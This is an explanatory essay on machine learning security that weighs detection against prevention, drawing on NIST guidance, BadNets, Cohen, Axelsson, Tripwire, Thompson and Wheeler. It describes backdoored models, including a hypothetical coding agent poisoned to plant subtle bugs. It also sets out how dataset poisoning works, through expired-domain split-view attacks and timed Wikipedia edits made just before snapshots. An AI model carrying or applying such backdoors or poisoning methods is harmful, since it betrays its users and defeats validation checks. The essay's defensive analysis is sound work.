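# Detection versus prevention in machine learning security

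## What would it mean for detection to replace prevention?

Security engineers can protect a computer system by keeping attackers out, or they can accept that some will get in and concentrate on detecting them and repairing the damage. Banks rely heavily on detection and repair. They can often reverse a fraudulent transfer after a customer reports it, and *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013) attributes the financial system's security mainly to the ease of undoing almost any transaction. A company that depends on a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, may be in a worse position. Suppose it discovers that a model it has used for months contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose. The company can switch the model off, but it may not know which of the thousands of answers, decisions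 or lines of code the model has already produced to distrust, since most of them are sound.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2028. Intelligence operatives poison the training data of a popular AI coding agent so that it plants exploitable bugs whenever it recognises an American software environment. The bugs are subtle and no more frequent than is normal for AI-written code. When the developer finds the backdoor nine months later, users have to treat every system updated in the interval as compromised, because nobody can separate the safe code from the poisoned code. The attackers are very lucky in this scenario, and its scale is extreme, but a single firm with one compromised model could face the same problem.

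### Prevention, detection, audit and recovery

A breach is any unauthorised change to, or use of, a system's data, training process, model or inputs. Prevention means stopping a breach from happening or from having any effect. Detection means finding out that a breach is happening or has happened. Recovery means returning the system, and whatever depends on it, to a trustworthy state.

These terms match fairly well with those in the Cybersecurity Framework, the guidance on managing security risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024), which applies to AI systems as well as conventional ones, sorts the outcomes an organisation should aim for into six functions. Govern covers strategy and responsibilities, and Identify covers knowing one's assets, suppliers and risks. Protect corresponds to prevention but is somewhat wider, since it includes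 safeguards that only reduce the impact of an attack. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises. Respond covers containing an incident and establishing its cause, and Recover covers restoring the affected assets and operations.

Audit is not one of the Framework's six functions. An audit examines records and files, usually after the fact, to establish what happened or whether a process followed its rules. It can serve detection, when an auditor finds an unnoticed breach, or recovery, when an investigator works out how far a known breach reached. NIST places log keeping, like backups, under Protect. Respond includes searching for an incident's root cause and preserving the evidence's integrity and provenance (the record of where it came from and what people did to it).

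Detection and recovery both need some prevention, at least around the logs and backups, because auditors can't rely on logs that an intruder can rewrite or restore a system from backups that an intruder can alter. A realistic proposal to replace prevention can therefore only be a proposal to replace most of it.

### How a model comes about, and where an attacker can interfere

A model is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers begin with data. For a classifier of street signs the data are photographs, each with a label stating which sign it shows; for a large language model they are mostly text from the internet. A training run then adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the model's outputs and the right answers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim as finding the weights Θ that minimise the sum

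Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i),

where x_i is a training input, z_i its correct label, F_Θ(x_i) the model's output for that input, and L a measure of the error. Nothing in the sum refers to inputs outside the training set. The examples are all that the run has to go on.

The training run produces a file of weights. Developers of language models usually train the model further on example answers written by people and on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Many then convert the file, commonly by quantisation, which stores each weight as an 8-bit or 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one so that the model needs less memory and can run on a phone. Deployment makes the model available to users, perhaps through a web interface or inside an application that gives it documents and lets it operate other software. From then on, it receives inputs from people the developer does not know.

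Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on such systems. They treat predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as language models, and within each group they sort attacks first by the attacker's objective: to disrupt the service, to make the system give wrong outputs, to extract private information or, with generative systems, to get round restrictions on use. They also distinguish attacks on training from attacks on deployed models, and that distinction matters most here. Spread along the whole path from data to inputs, the main attacks look like this:

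| Stage | What the attacker does | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inserts or alters training examples | Data poisoning |
| Training run | Alters the training code, its source of random numbers or a software library | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Weights | Edits the weights, or publishes a ready-made model with a backdoor in it | Model poisoning |
| Conversion | Prepares a model that turns harmful when somebody quantises it | No separate name in the taxonomy |
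| Deployment | Queries the model to copy it, to learn about its training data or to exhaust its computing resources | Model extraction; membership inference and data reconstruction; energy-latency attack |
| Inputs | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it; writes a prompt that overrides the developer's restrictions; hides instructions in a web page that the model will read | Evasion; direct prompting attack; indirect prompt injection |

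Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some forms are easier to notice than others. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to give the wrong output in response to a trigger, which can be a whole input or a feature of one. The attacker has to plant this association during training and then present the trigger during use, which in principle gives the defender two chances to notice.

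Conversion is easy to overlook because it seems to change only a model's format. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited widely used quantisation methods to produce a harmful language model from a full-precision version that appeared benign. A company that tests the original file and then deploys the quantised one has not tested the model it is using.

The attacker's view of the system matters at every stage. White-box access includes the model's weights, while black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. Defenders may also have only black-box access. For example, a firm that rents a model from a cloud provider may have to look for a backdoor without seeing the weights that contain it.

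### Has it changed, or is it harmful?

Engineers use "detection" to mean either finding that an object has changed since some earlier moment or finding that it behaves harmfully, and the two are largely unrelated.

An integrity check compares an object with a trusted reference recorded earlier to show whether the object has changed. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. For example, many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains behind those addresses and serve different pictures from them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the dataset's publisher post the hashes and that everyone who downloads the data recompute and compare them. An attestation, which extends the idea from files to processes, is a signed statement by a person, an organisation or a piece of hardware that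 a certain process ran on certain inputs.

A matching hash is not evidence of good behaviour. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the publisher recorded the reference hash, every later copy of the poisoned model will match it. A mismatch is not evidence of bad behaviour either, since quantisation rewrites the whole weights file and nearly everyone does it for innocent reasons.

*BadNets* is the classic demonstration of the gap. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who sends a network design to be trained by an outside firm they do not fully trust. The user measures the trained model's accuracy on a validation set, a collection of labelled images that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches some target. A dishonest trainer can pass this test. The researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled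 them as speed limit signs. The classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images but mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed limit signs. The validation images carried no stickers, so the test could not distinguish this model from one trained honestly. Later retraining did not remove the backdoor either. When the researchers retrained a backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

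An integrity check would not have helped this user, because there had never been a clean version of the model to compare against. Inspecting the weights would not have helped much either. Banerjee and Aarne point out that conventional software follows a programmer's explicit instructions, and security tools can flag changes to them, whereas poisoned data becomes part of a model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious mark. Harmful behaviour is also weak evidence of a breach, because clean models go wrong too under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing. A defender who sees a strange output has to decide whether an attacker or an unfamiliar input caused it.

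### What detection would have to deliver

Detection can replace prevention only if it is reliable against an attacker who knows about it, occurs before any irreversible harm, and is followed by recovery to a known good state.

A detector's reliability is hard to establish because an attacker who knows how it works can keep adjusting an attack until it passes. Vassilev and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. They want anyone who proposes a new defence to try to break it as well, since many defences looked powerful until somebody devised an attack that their inventors had not foreseen. A detection rate measured against a fixed collection of known attacks probably overstates how well the detector will work against someone who has studied it. Preventive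 measures face adaptive attackers too, but if a company has given up prevention, nothing else stops an attack that the detector misses.

Whether detection comes in time depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. If a backdoored classifier sorts holiday photographs, its owner can sort them again, but if it steers a car, the car may have crossed a junction before anybody looks at a log. Detecting a theft of medical records or model weights also doesn't remove the thief's copy. Vassilev and colleagues list recognising that a model is under attack among the field's unsolved challenges, and they value it because it would let the defender act before information leaks or harmful behaviour begins. A filter that inspects each input and blocks hostile ones before the model answers is a borderline case. It works by detecting, but it belongs with prevention because it stops the attack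 from having any effect.

Recovery requires a clean version to restore. NIST asks organisations to verify the integrity of backups before restoring from them, then to verify the restored assets and confirm that operations are back to normal. For a conventional server, this often means reinstalling software from a clean copy. The owner of a poisoned model has to find out when the poison entered, because earlier versions may also contain it and retraining on the same data may reintroduce it. Methods for tracing the bad examples and repairing the weights, even when they succeed, fix only the model. Recovery also has to address the model's earlier outputs, such as loans it approved and code it wrote.

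### A simple loss model

A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any real system. Let the expected loss per year be

a × s × [I + d(hT + R) + (1 − d)L].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attacks per year | 1 |
| s | Share of attacks that succeed | 0.5 |
| I | Irreversible harm from a successful attack | $0 or $5 million |
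| d | Probability that the defender detects a successful attack | 0.95 |
| h | Harm per day until detection | $10,000 |
| T | Days until detection | 10 |
| R | Cost of recovery | $200,000 |
| L | Loss if nobody ever detects the attack | $4 million |

Prevention changes s, while detection changes d and T, and good preparation for recovery keeps R low. When there is no irreversible harm, a detected attack costs hT + R = $300,000. With a detection probability of 0.95, detected attacks contribute 0.95 × $300,000 = $285,000 and undetected attacks contribute 0.05 × $4 million = $200,000. Half of the sum is $242,500 a year. This is roughly the bank's situation, and a company in it might reasonably spend its money on better monitoring.

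If I is $5 million and everything else is unchanged, the expected loss is about $2.74 million. Better detection does not reduce I, so even a perfect detector that raised the alarm at once (d = 1, T = 0) would leave an expected loss of $2.6 million. A preventive measure that halved s would halve the expected loss to about $1.37 million.

On the same figures, raising d by one percentage point saves $18,500 a year, whatever the value of I, the irreversible harm. Lowering s by a point saves $4,850 when I is zero and $54,850 when I is $5 million. The savings are equal when I is about $1.4 million. That threshold is not a rule for spending, because a point of detection and a point of prevention will not cost the same to obtain, but it shows how much the comparison depends on I, which no detector affects.

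The favourable result at I = 0 also depends on the values of d and R, both of which are uncertain in machine learning. If the attacker has studied the detector and d drops to 0.5, the expected loss rises from $242,500 to about $1.08 million. If d stays at 0.95 but no clean version of the model exists, and checking everything the model produced brings R to $3 million, the loss is about $1.57 million. If detection takes nine months, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, and the recovery cost stays at its original value, the loss is roughly $1.48 million.

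The formula leaves out some effects that would help the defender. A good chance of discovery and punishment may discourage attackers and so lower a. The formula also treats irreversible harm as a fixed amount that occurs the moment an attack succeeds, but in practice such harm may build up over weeks, as when a model leaks one record after another. Early detection would then prevent part of the harm, and the defender would have to count the leak partly under h.

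## When is detection enough in conventional software?

The best-known argument for preferring detection to prevention centers on deterrence, which would lower the number of attacks in the loss model. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, made this argument in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004). By 2013 he had gone further and called access control, the main preventive measure in ordinary computing, a failure. Access control decides who may do what to which file or service.

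### Lampson's argument and where it fails

Most houses and shops are easy to rob. Lampson argues that people accept this because burglars go to prison often enough to make burglary an unattractive career, and a lock only has to deter casual intruders. He assumes that attackers weigh their gain against the cost of punishment times its probability. For example, an attack that earns $50,000 with a 2% chance of punishment is worthwhile unless the punishment costs the attacker more than $2.5 million. If better records raise the chance to 20%, the punishment only has to cost more than $250,000.

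Near-perfect defences exist, but they are too expensive and inconvenient for general use. Safe deposit boxes are very secure, for example, but people keep few of their belongings in them. *Perspectives on Security* (Lampson, 2015) described how the same inconvenience weakens access control. Refused requests stop people from doing their work, so administrators loosen the rules, usually too much. Employees complain at once if they have too little access, but nobody notices that they have too much until an audit or a disaster.

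Lampson would keep access control but make it coarser. He would rely mainly on authentication, which establishes who made a request, and auditing, which records what they did. Reliable records of both let a defender identify the offender and work out which changes to reverse. He expects the result to be much better than current practice, though not perfect.

Banks are close to the ideal case because their transfers are reversible, and other systems can imitate them to some extent. Lecture notes from the University of Washington divide recovery into selective replay and compensation. In selective replay, an engineer returns the system to a good state and repeats the later actions, leaving out the attacker's. Compensation makes up for the damage without changing the system's history, as when exchanges cancelled orders after the 2010 "Flash Crash" in the US stock market.

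The notes also give free credit monitoring after a data breach as an example of compensation, but here the argument fails because monitoring can't make the victims' details private again. Lampson acknowledges that recovery helps a lot with the integrity and availability of data but does not help with secrecy.

Physical damage is no easier to reverse. Lampson mentions an intruder who causes a missile to be fired as an example of an integrity failure, and even an accurate audit log would not undo the damage.

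Deterrence also requires an attacker who can be punished. Lampson notes that in national security the stakes are higher and there are no police or courts to deal with attackers, so avoiding mistakes matters more. If the probability of punishment is zero, an attack is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the money and effort it takes. The intelligence operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario probably face no risk of punishment.

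Even when harm can be reversed and attackers can be punished, someone has to notice the breach. In 2015 Lampson listed intrusion detection (software that watches a system for signs of attack) among the ideas that had failed, although he measured success by wide adoption rather than accuracy. Banks avoid much of the difficulty because their customers notice many of the breaches. A defender without such customers has to rely on automatic detection, which has one logical limit and one statistical limit.

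### Why no program can recognise every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, turned to detection because he thought prevention might be infeasible wherever people share programs widely. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He then proved that no detector can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus. The proof runs as follows.

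1. Suppose that a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D always finishes and answers "virus" if the program is a virus and "not a virus" if it is not.
2. An attacker writes a program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that contains a copy of D and runs it on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. Suppose D answers "virus". CV then infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and D is wrong.
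5. Suppose D answers "not a virus". CV then infects another program, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.
6. D has no other answer to give, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The second step requires CV to hand its own text to the detector, which programs can do. Programmers have long written programs that print exact copies of themselves, and Thompson's compiler attack, described below, depends on the same technique.

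Watching what a program does, instead of examining its text, has the same problem. Cohen points out that a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, is a virus by his definition if it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only when given the right input. To know in advance whether an input will trigger the viral behaviour, the defender has to judge the input by its appearance, which the proof shows cannot be done perfectly.

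The theorem rules out a detector that always answers and is never wrong, but it allows detectors that make mistakes. For any particular virus, a defender can build a detector that catches it, but an attacker can get past any given detector with a different virus. For example, Cohen describes a virus that marks infected files by writing 1234567 on the first line. A defender can stop it with a program that refuses to run any file starting with that number, and the attacker can respond by changing the mark to 123456.

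Cohen therefore suggests that a defender might tolerate some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch most viruses. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm when a program makes an unusually large number of requests that are rare in normal use. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but doing so slows the virus down.

The proof also affects recovery. Cohen notes that precise removal depends on precise detection, because a defender must know which programs are infected to remove only those. A cruder method is to delete every file written after the virus arrived. This works without identifying the infected files, but it also destroys all the legitimate work done since then.

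### Why an accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms

A detector that makes mistakes is useful only if people can act on its alarms. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows how hard this is to achieve when attacks are rare. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging whether an alarm signals an attack.

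Let I stand for a hostile record in a system's log and A for an alarm. The detection rate P(A|I) is the probability that a hostile record sets off an alarm, and the false alarm rate P(A|¬I) is the probability that an innocent one does. The person answering the alarm instead wants to know P(I|A), the probability that the record behind an alarm is hostile.

True alarms come from records that are hostile and set off the detector, and they make up P(I) × P(A|I) of all records. False alarms come from innocent records that also set it off, and they make up P(¬I) × P(A|¬I). Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' theorem:

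P(I|A) = P(I) P(A|I) / [P(I) P(A|I) + P(¬I) P(A|¬I)].

Axelsson imagines a small site with a few dozen users whose computers generate 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. So 20 of the million records come from attempted intrusions, which gives P(I) = 0.00002 and P(¬I) = 0.99998.

Now suppose the detector never misses a hostile record and gives a false alarm on only 1 innocent record in 100,000. Then

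P(I|A) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67.

In a batch of 100,000 records, the two hostile ones set off two alarms and the innocent ones set off about one. About one alarm in three is therefore false, even though the detector catches every hostile record and almost never flags an innocent one. The table applies the same formula to other false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector catches every hostile record | Share of alarms that are real, if it catches 70% |
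|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 93% |

Catching more attacks does little to make an alarm more trustworthy. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real from 58% to 67%. Keeping detection at 70% and cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in a million increases that share from 58% to 93%. A higher detection rate still matters because the defender misses fewer attacks.

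Axelsson worries that operators may ignore real alarms after too many false ones. He found no experiments on intrusion detection operators, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. In the published tests he reviewed, several detectors gave false alarms ten to a thousand times as often as his scenario allows, although some that looked for known attack patterns came close to that limit. Those results are too old to be good evidence about current products.

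Axelsson makes clear that his figure of two attempted intrusions a day is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If the same site suffers one intrusion a month, it has 10 hostile records in 30 million. A detector that catches every hostile record and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then raises about 300 false alarms a month and 10 true ones, so only 3% of its alarms are real.

The formula also helps explain why banks do well. Customers pick out the payments they dispute from millions of others, which raises the base rate before the bank runs any software. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tenth of disputed payments are fraudulent. If a test catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, about 89% of the payments it flags will be fraudulent. The same 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for Axelsson's site.

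### Comparing files instead of judging them

A defender can avoid Cohen's limit by checking whether two files are identical, as an integrity check does. Whether a program will ever do something harmful is undecidable in general, but comparing two files byte by byte always finishes and gives the right answer. Integrity checks normally compare hashes instead of the full files.

Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe an early and popular tool of this kind for Unix. They wrote it in response to repeated internet break-ins, after which administrators had struggled to find all the hidden ways back in that the intruders had left. In *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire*, they illustrate the need with an administrator named Ellen, who discovers that somebody logged in to several machines at 3 a.m. with full privileges and deleted the audit files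 before leaving. Without the audit trail that Lampson's approach depends on, Ellen has to look for evidence in the remaining files.

Tripwire records a fingerprint of each file the administrator chooses to monitor. It later recomputes the fingerprints and reports any changed, added or deleted files. An intruder with full privileges can alter a file's contents without changing its length or modification date, so checking only those would not be enough. The fingerprint also has to be long. On an ordinary workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford could find a different file with the same 16-bit fingerprint as the Unix login program in 0.42 seconds, and one with the same 32-bit fingerprint in four hours. They found no match for a 128-bit fingerprint after searching for several weeks on 130 workstations.

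Cohen's contradictory virus is not a problem for Tripwire. If it infects the login program, the program's bytes change and so does the fingerprint. The virus cannot make Tripwire's result wrong by changing its behavior in response, because Tripwire checks the bytes in the file, not what the program will do.

Axelsson's problem returns, however, if an administrator treats every change as an attack, because most files on a computer are supposed to change. Kim and Spafford describe how tedious it is to look for a dangerous change of file ownership among reports of thousands of changed access times, and they designed Tripwire to let administrators choose which changes it reports. The best files to monitor are the system's own programs. They normally change only when an administrator installs an update, so an unexplained change is strong evidence of a break-in.

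The reference has to be safe as well, because an intruder who can rewrite Tripwire's database can make any altered file pass. Kim and Spafford recommend keeping the database on read-only media, so the computer can read the fingerprints but not change them. This makes legitimate updates more awkward, since the administrator needs a secure way to install a new database each time.

Software publishers face this problem on a larger scale. Suppose an attacker takes over a publisher's website and gives one victim a tampered program and a matching fingerprint. The victim checks the program against the fingerprint and finds nothing wrong. An append-only transparency log makes this deception harder to hide. The log is a public list of fingerprints. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one without being noticed.

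A common design hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. Altering any old entry changes that final hash. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular fingerprint by supplying about 20 hashes, from which a user can recompute the final one. A similar proof shows that today's list is yesterday's list with new entries added at the end. Web browsers use such logs for the certificates that verify websites' identities, so a site's owner can look for certificates they never requested.

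An attacker can still enter the fingerprint of a malicious program in a log, but doing so leaves public evidence, much as Lampson would want. This evidence is hard to destroy, unlike Ellen's audit files, though somebody still has to look at it. Users and independent monitors also have to compare the final hashes they receive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show different lists to different people.

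Neither Tripwire nor a log can establish where a program came from. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into an executable that the computer runs. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's build system can insert malicious code into the executable without changing the source, before anyone records the executable's fingerprint. A digital signature does not solve this problem, because a compromised publisher can sign the tampered file too.

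Reproducible builds address this gap. If compiling the same source always gives the same bytes, anyone can repeat the build and compare the result with the published program. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96% of packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible in its continuous tests, which build each package twice in deliberately different environments. Getting there took about a decade of engineering. Much of the variation between builds came from harmless details such as the build time, the folder name or the order in which the computer listed the files. Developers removed or standardised these and recorded any other settings that a rebuilder would need. The 96% figure measures how many packages people can check this way, not how many they have checked.

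### When the reference itself is suspect

A rebuild compares one compiler's output with another's, and if both compilers are corrupt in the same way, the outputs will match. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how an attacker could arrange this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra text.

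He then described how a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose a programmer wants it to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so the programmer first writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the source and compiles it. The resulting executable translates "\v" to 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler executable builds it into the next.

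Thompson used the same method to hide an attack. He added code that recognised when the compiler was working on the Unix login program and made the resulting program accept a password he knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. He compiled the altered source once and then restored the original, but every compiler built from that clean source with the corrupted executable would still contain both pieces.

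Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson tried the attack on a victim who never noticed it, even after translating the executable back into readable instructions. The compiler had also corrupted the program that did the translating.

None of the checks described so far would reveal the attack. The corrupted compiler matches its recorded fingerprint and may appear in a public log. If a hundred people rebuild it from the clean source using copies of the same corrupted executable, all their results will match the published file. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from untrusted code.

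Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found a way to check the compiler by using a second, unrelated one. In the simplest case, let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler. Write X(s) for the program that results from compiling s with compiler X. The test has two compilations and a comparison:

B = T(s), C = B(s), and then check whether C = A.

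B will not be identical to A, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But if T has translated s correctly, B behaves as s specifies. The second compilation uses B to compile s again, to produce C. If A has not been tampered with, it also came from compiling s with a compiler that behaved as s specifies, so C and A should be identical bit for bit. If A contains a hidden attack that copies itself from one compiler to the next, B does not have it, so neither does C, and the two will not match. If a different compiler built A, a more general version of the method starts from that compiler's source.

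Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, a match shows that the executable corresponds to its source. One assumption is that the compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. Another is that T compiles this particular source correctly. T can otherwise be untrustworthy, or even malicious, as long as its malicious code does not affect the test. Wheeler explains on his web page about the method that an attacker has to corrupt both A and every compiler used in the test, while the defender can choose those compilers after the attack or write a new one.

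Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The work on GCC shows that a mismatch is not proof of an attack. Many attempts by Wheeler and a colleague unexpectedly failed, and they had to find out why before the method worked.

A match shows that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source, but not that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler's example is a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally reveal this. A person still has to read the source, and because of Cohen's proof, no tool can do all of that work perfectly. The method also doesn't check the hardware. Thompson warned that an attacker could hide a similar attack at a lower level, and Wheeler agrees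 that checking whether two chips are the same is much harder than comparing two files.

### What conventional software supplies

Detection in conventional software relies heavily on having a canonical copy, the version of a program that its publisher released. After a break-in, an administrator can compare the installed programs with this copy and replace any that were altered, without working out what the intruder's code was meant to do. This makes recovery much easier, because understanding hostile code is slow and Cohen proved that no general method can recognise it.

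If the canonical copy is malicious, somebody has to be able to find the problem. Source code makes this possible, though not easy. A reviewer who finds a secret password in a login program can point to the line, delete it and rebuild the program. The review is useful only if the executable was built from that source, and a deterministic build lets other people confirm this.

A company that buys a closed-source program can detect changes made after its release, but has to trust the vendor about everything that happened earlier. The user of a machine learning model may be in the same position. The model's developer may be too, to some extent, because there is no readable source for the model's behaviour and a training run is harder to repeat than a software build.

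## What can checks on training data establish?

Training data are the closest thing a model has to source code. They determine most of what the model learns, people can read them, and a developer can hash them as an administrator hashes system programs. A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed, so someone must still judge whether they were harmless when first hashed.

With the largest datasets even the comparison is difficult, because there may be no fixed copy to compare with.

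### Datasets that are lists of links

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could gain that ability, and found that the way publishers distribute image datasets makes it easy. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download each image from its original site.

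People lease web domains, so anyone can buy a domain name once its current holder stops paying. The dataset's published list of URLs and captions stays the same, but people who download the dataset later receive whatever the new holder serves. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is roughly 41,000 of about 408 million images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were hosted on expired domains that anyone could buy for under $1,000 in total, because the dataset had taken nearly a year to collect.

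The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the domains change hands. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so the experiment did no harm.

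An attacker of this kind cannot change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions are already suitable. For example, the attacker could buy domains whose captions mention apples and serve a particular photograph from them, to make a model mistake that photograph for a picture of an apple. Carlini and colleagues simulated such attacks on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify the chosen picture in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

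They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. In an older collection, CC3M, one domain had both a new owner and altered pictures, but the owner was a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every request.

### What hashes cost

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the publisher records a standard hash, such as SHA-256, of each picture when compiling the dataset, and everyone who downloads the dataset discards pictures whose hashes no longer match. If the publisher and the download software can be trusted, this check amounts to prevention, because the poisoned pictures never reach the training run.

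Website owners often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures for innocent reasons, and each of these changes the hash, so a hash check rejects harmless pictures too. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of the CC3M dataset from 2018. When they downloaded pictures from the same 3.3 million addresses in 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring matching hashes would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online, perhaps without stopping any attack.

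A perceptual hash is a more tolerant check. It stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so using it would keep most of the resized and re-encoded pictures. However, an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original. COYO-700M's publisher supplies perceptual hashes, which help to identify harmless changes but give little protection against an attacker.

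Practice has improved, though unevenly. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. A later revision of the paper lists three datasets that came out after its first version and still had no hashes.

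A developer can at least freeze the data once they arrive. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that outside sources change without notice of a new version, and that the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the developer's software records the state of the source at the time. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can save an unalterable snapshot of a dataset, so that the developer knows which version a training run used. The developer also needs to save the collection software's settings, because changing a rule about which data go where can alter a dataset's composition even when no source has changed.

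### When the reference copy contains the poison

Wikipedia, a major source of text for language models, publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on these fixed copies instead of the live site. Carlini and colleagues showed that this schedule allows a different attack, which they call frontrunning. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular article, usually to within about half an hour, and make a malicious edit just beforehand.

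Wikipedia's volunteers are good at detecting vandalism and often reverse it within minutes. But about a third of reversals take more than an hour, and a reversal made after a snapshot is taken does not change the snapshot. The researchers used 18 months of edit records, without making any edits of their own, to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on offenders, would reduce this figure considerably. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%.

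A hash doesn't help here because the official snapshot is itself poisoned. The remedy is to allow more time for detection before anything irreversible happens. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The delay only helps against edits that a person can recognise as malicious.

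A fixed list of images also does not guarantee acceptable content. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B in December 2023. By then, developers had used the dataset to build the image generator Stable Diffusion and many systems derived from it, and nobody could fully list those systems.

### What governments recommend

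Security agencies have since turned much of this research into advice. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

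The most definite recommendations concern integrity. Publishers should attach a hash to every raw item and periodically download the items again to check for changes. Users should discard anything that fails the hash check and digitally sign the dataset when they receive it. Anyone who revises the dataset should sign the revision. An append-only ledger should record where the data came from and every later change, which also helps investigators trace poisoned data after an attack. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data.

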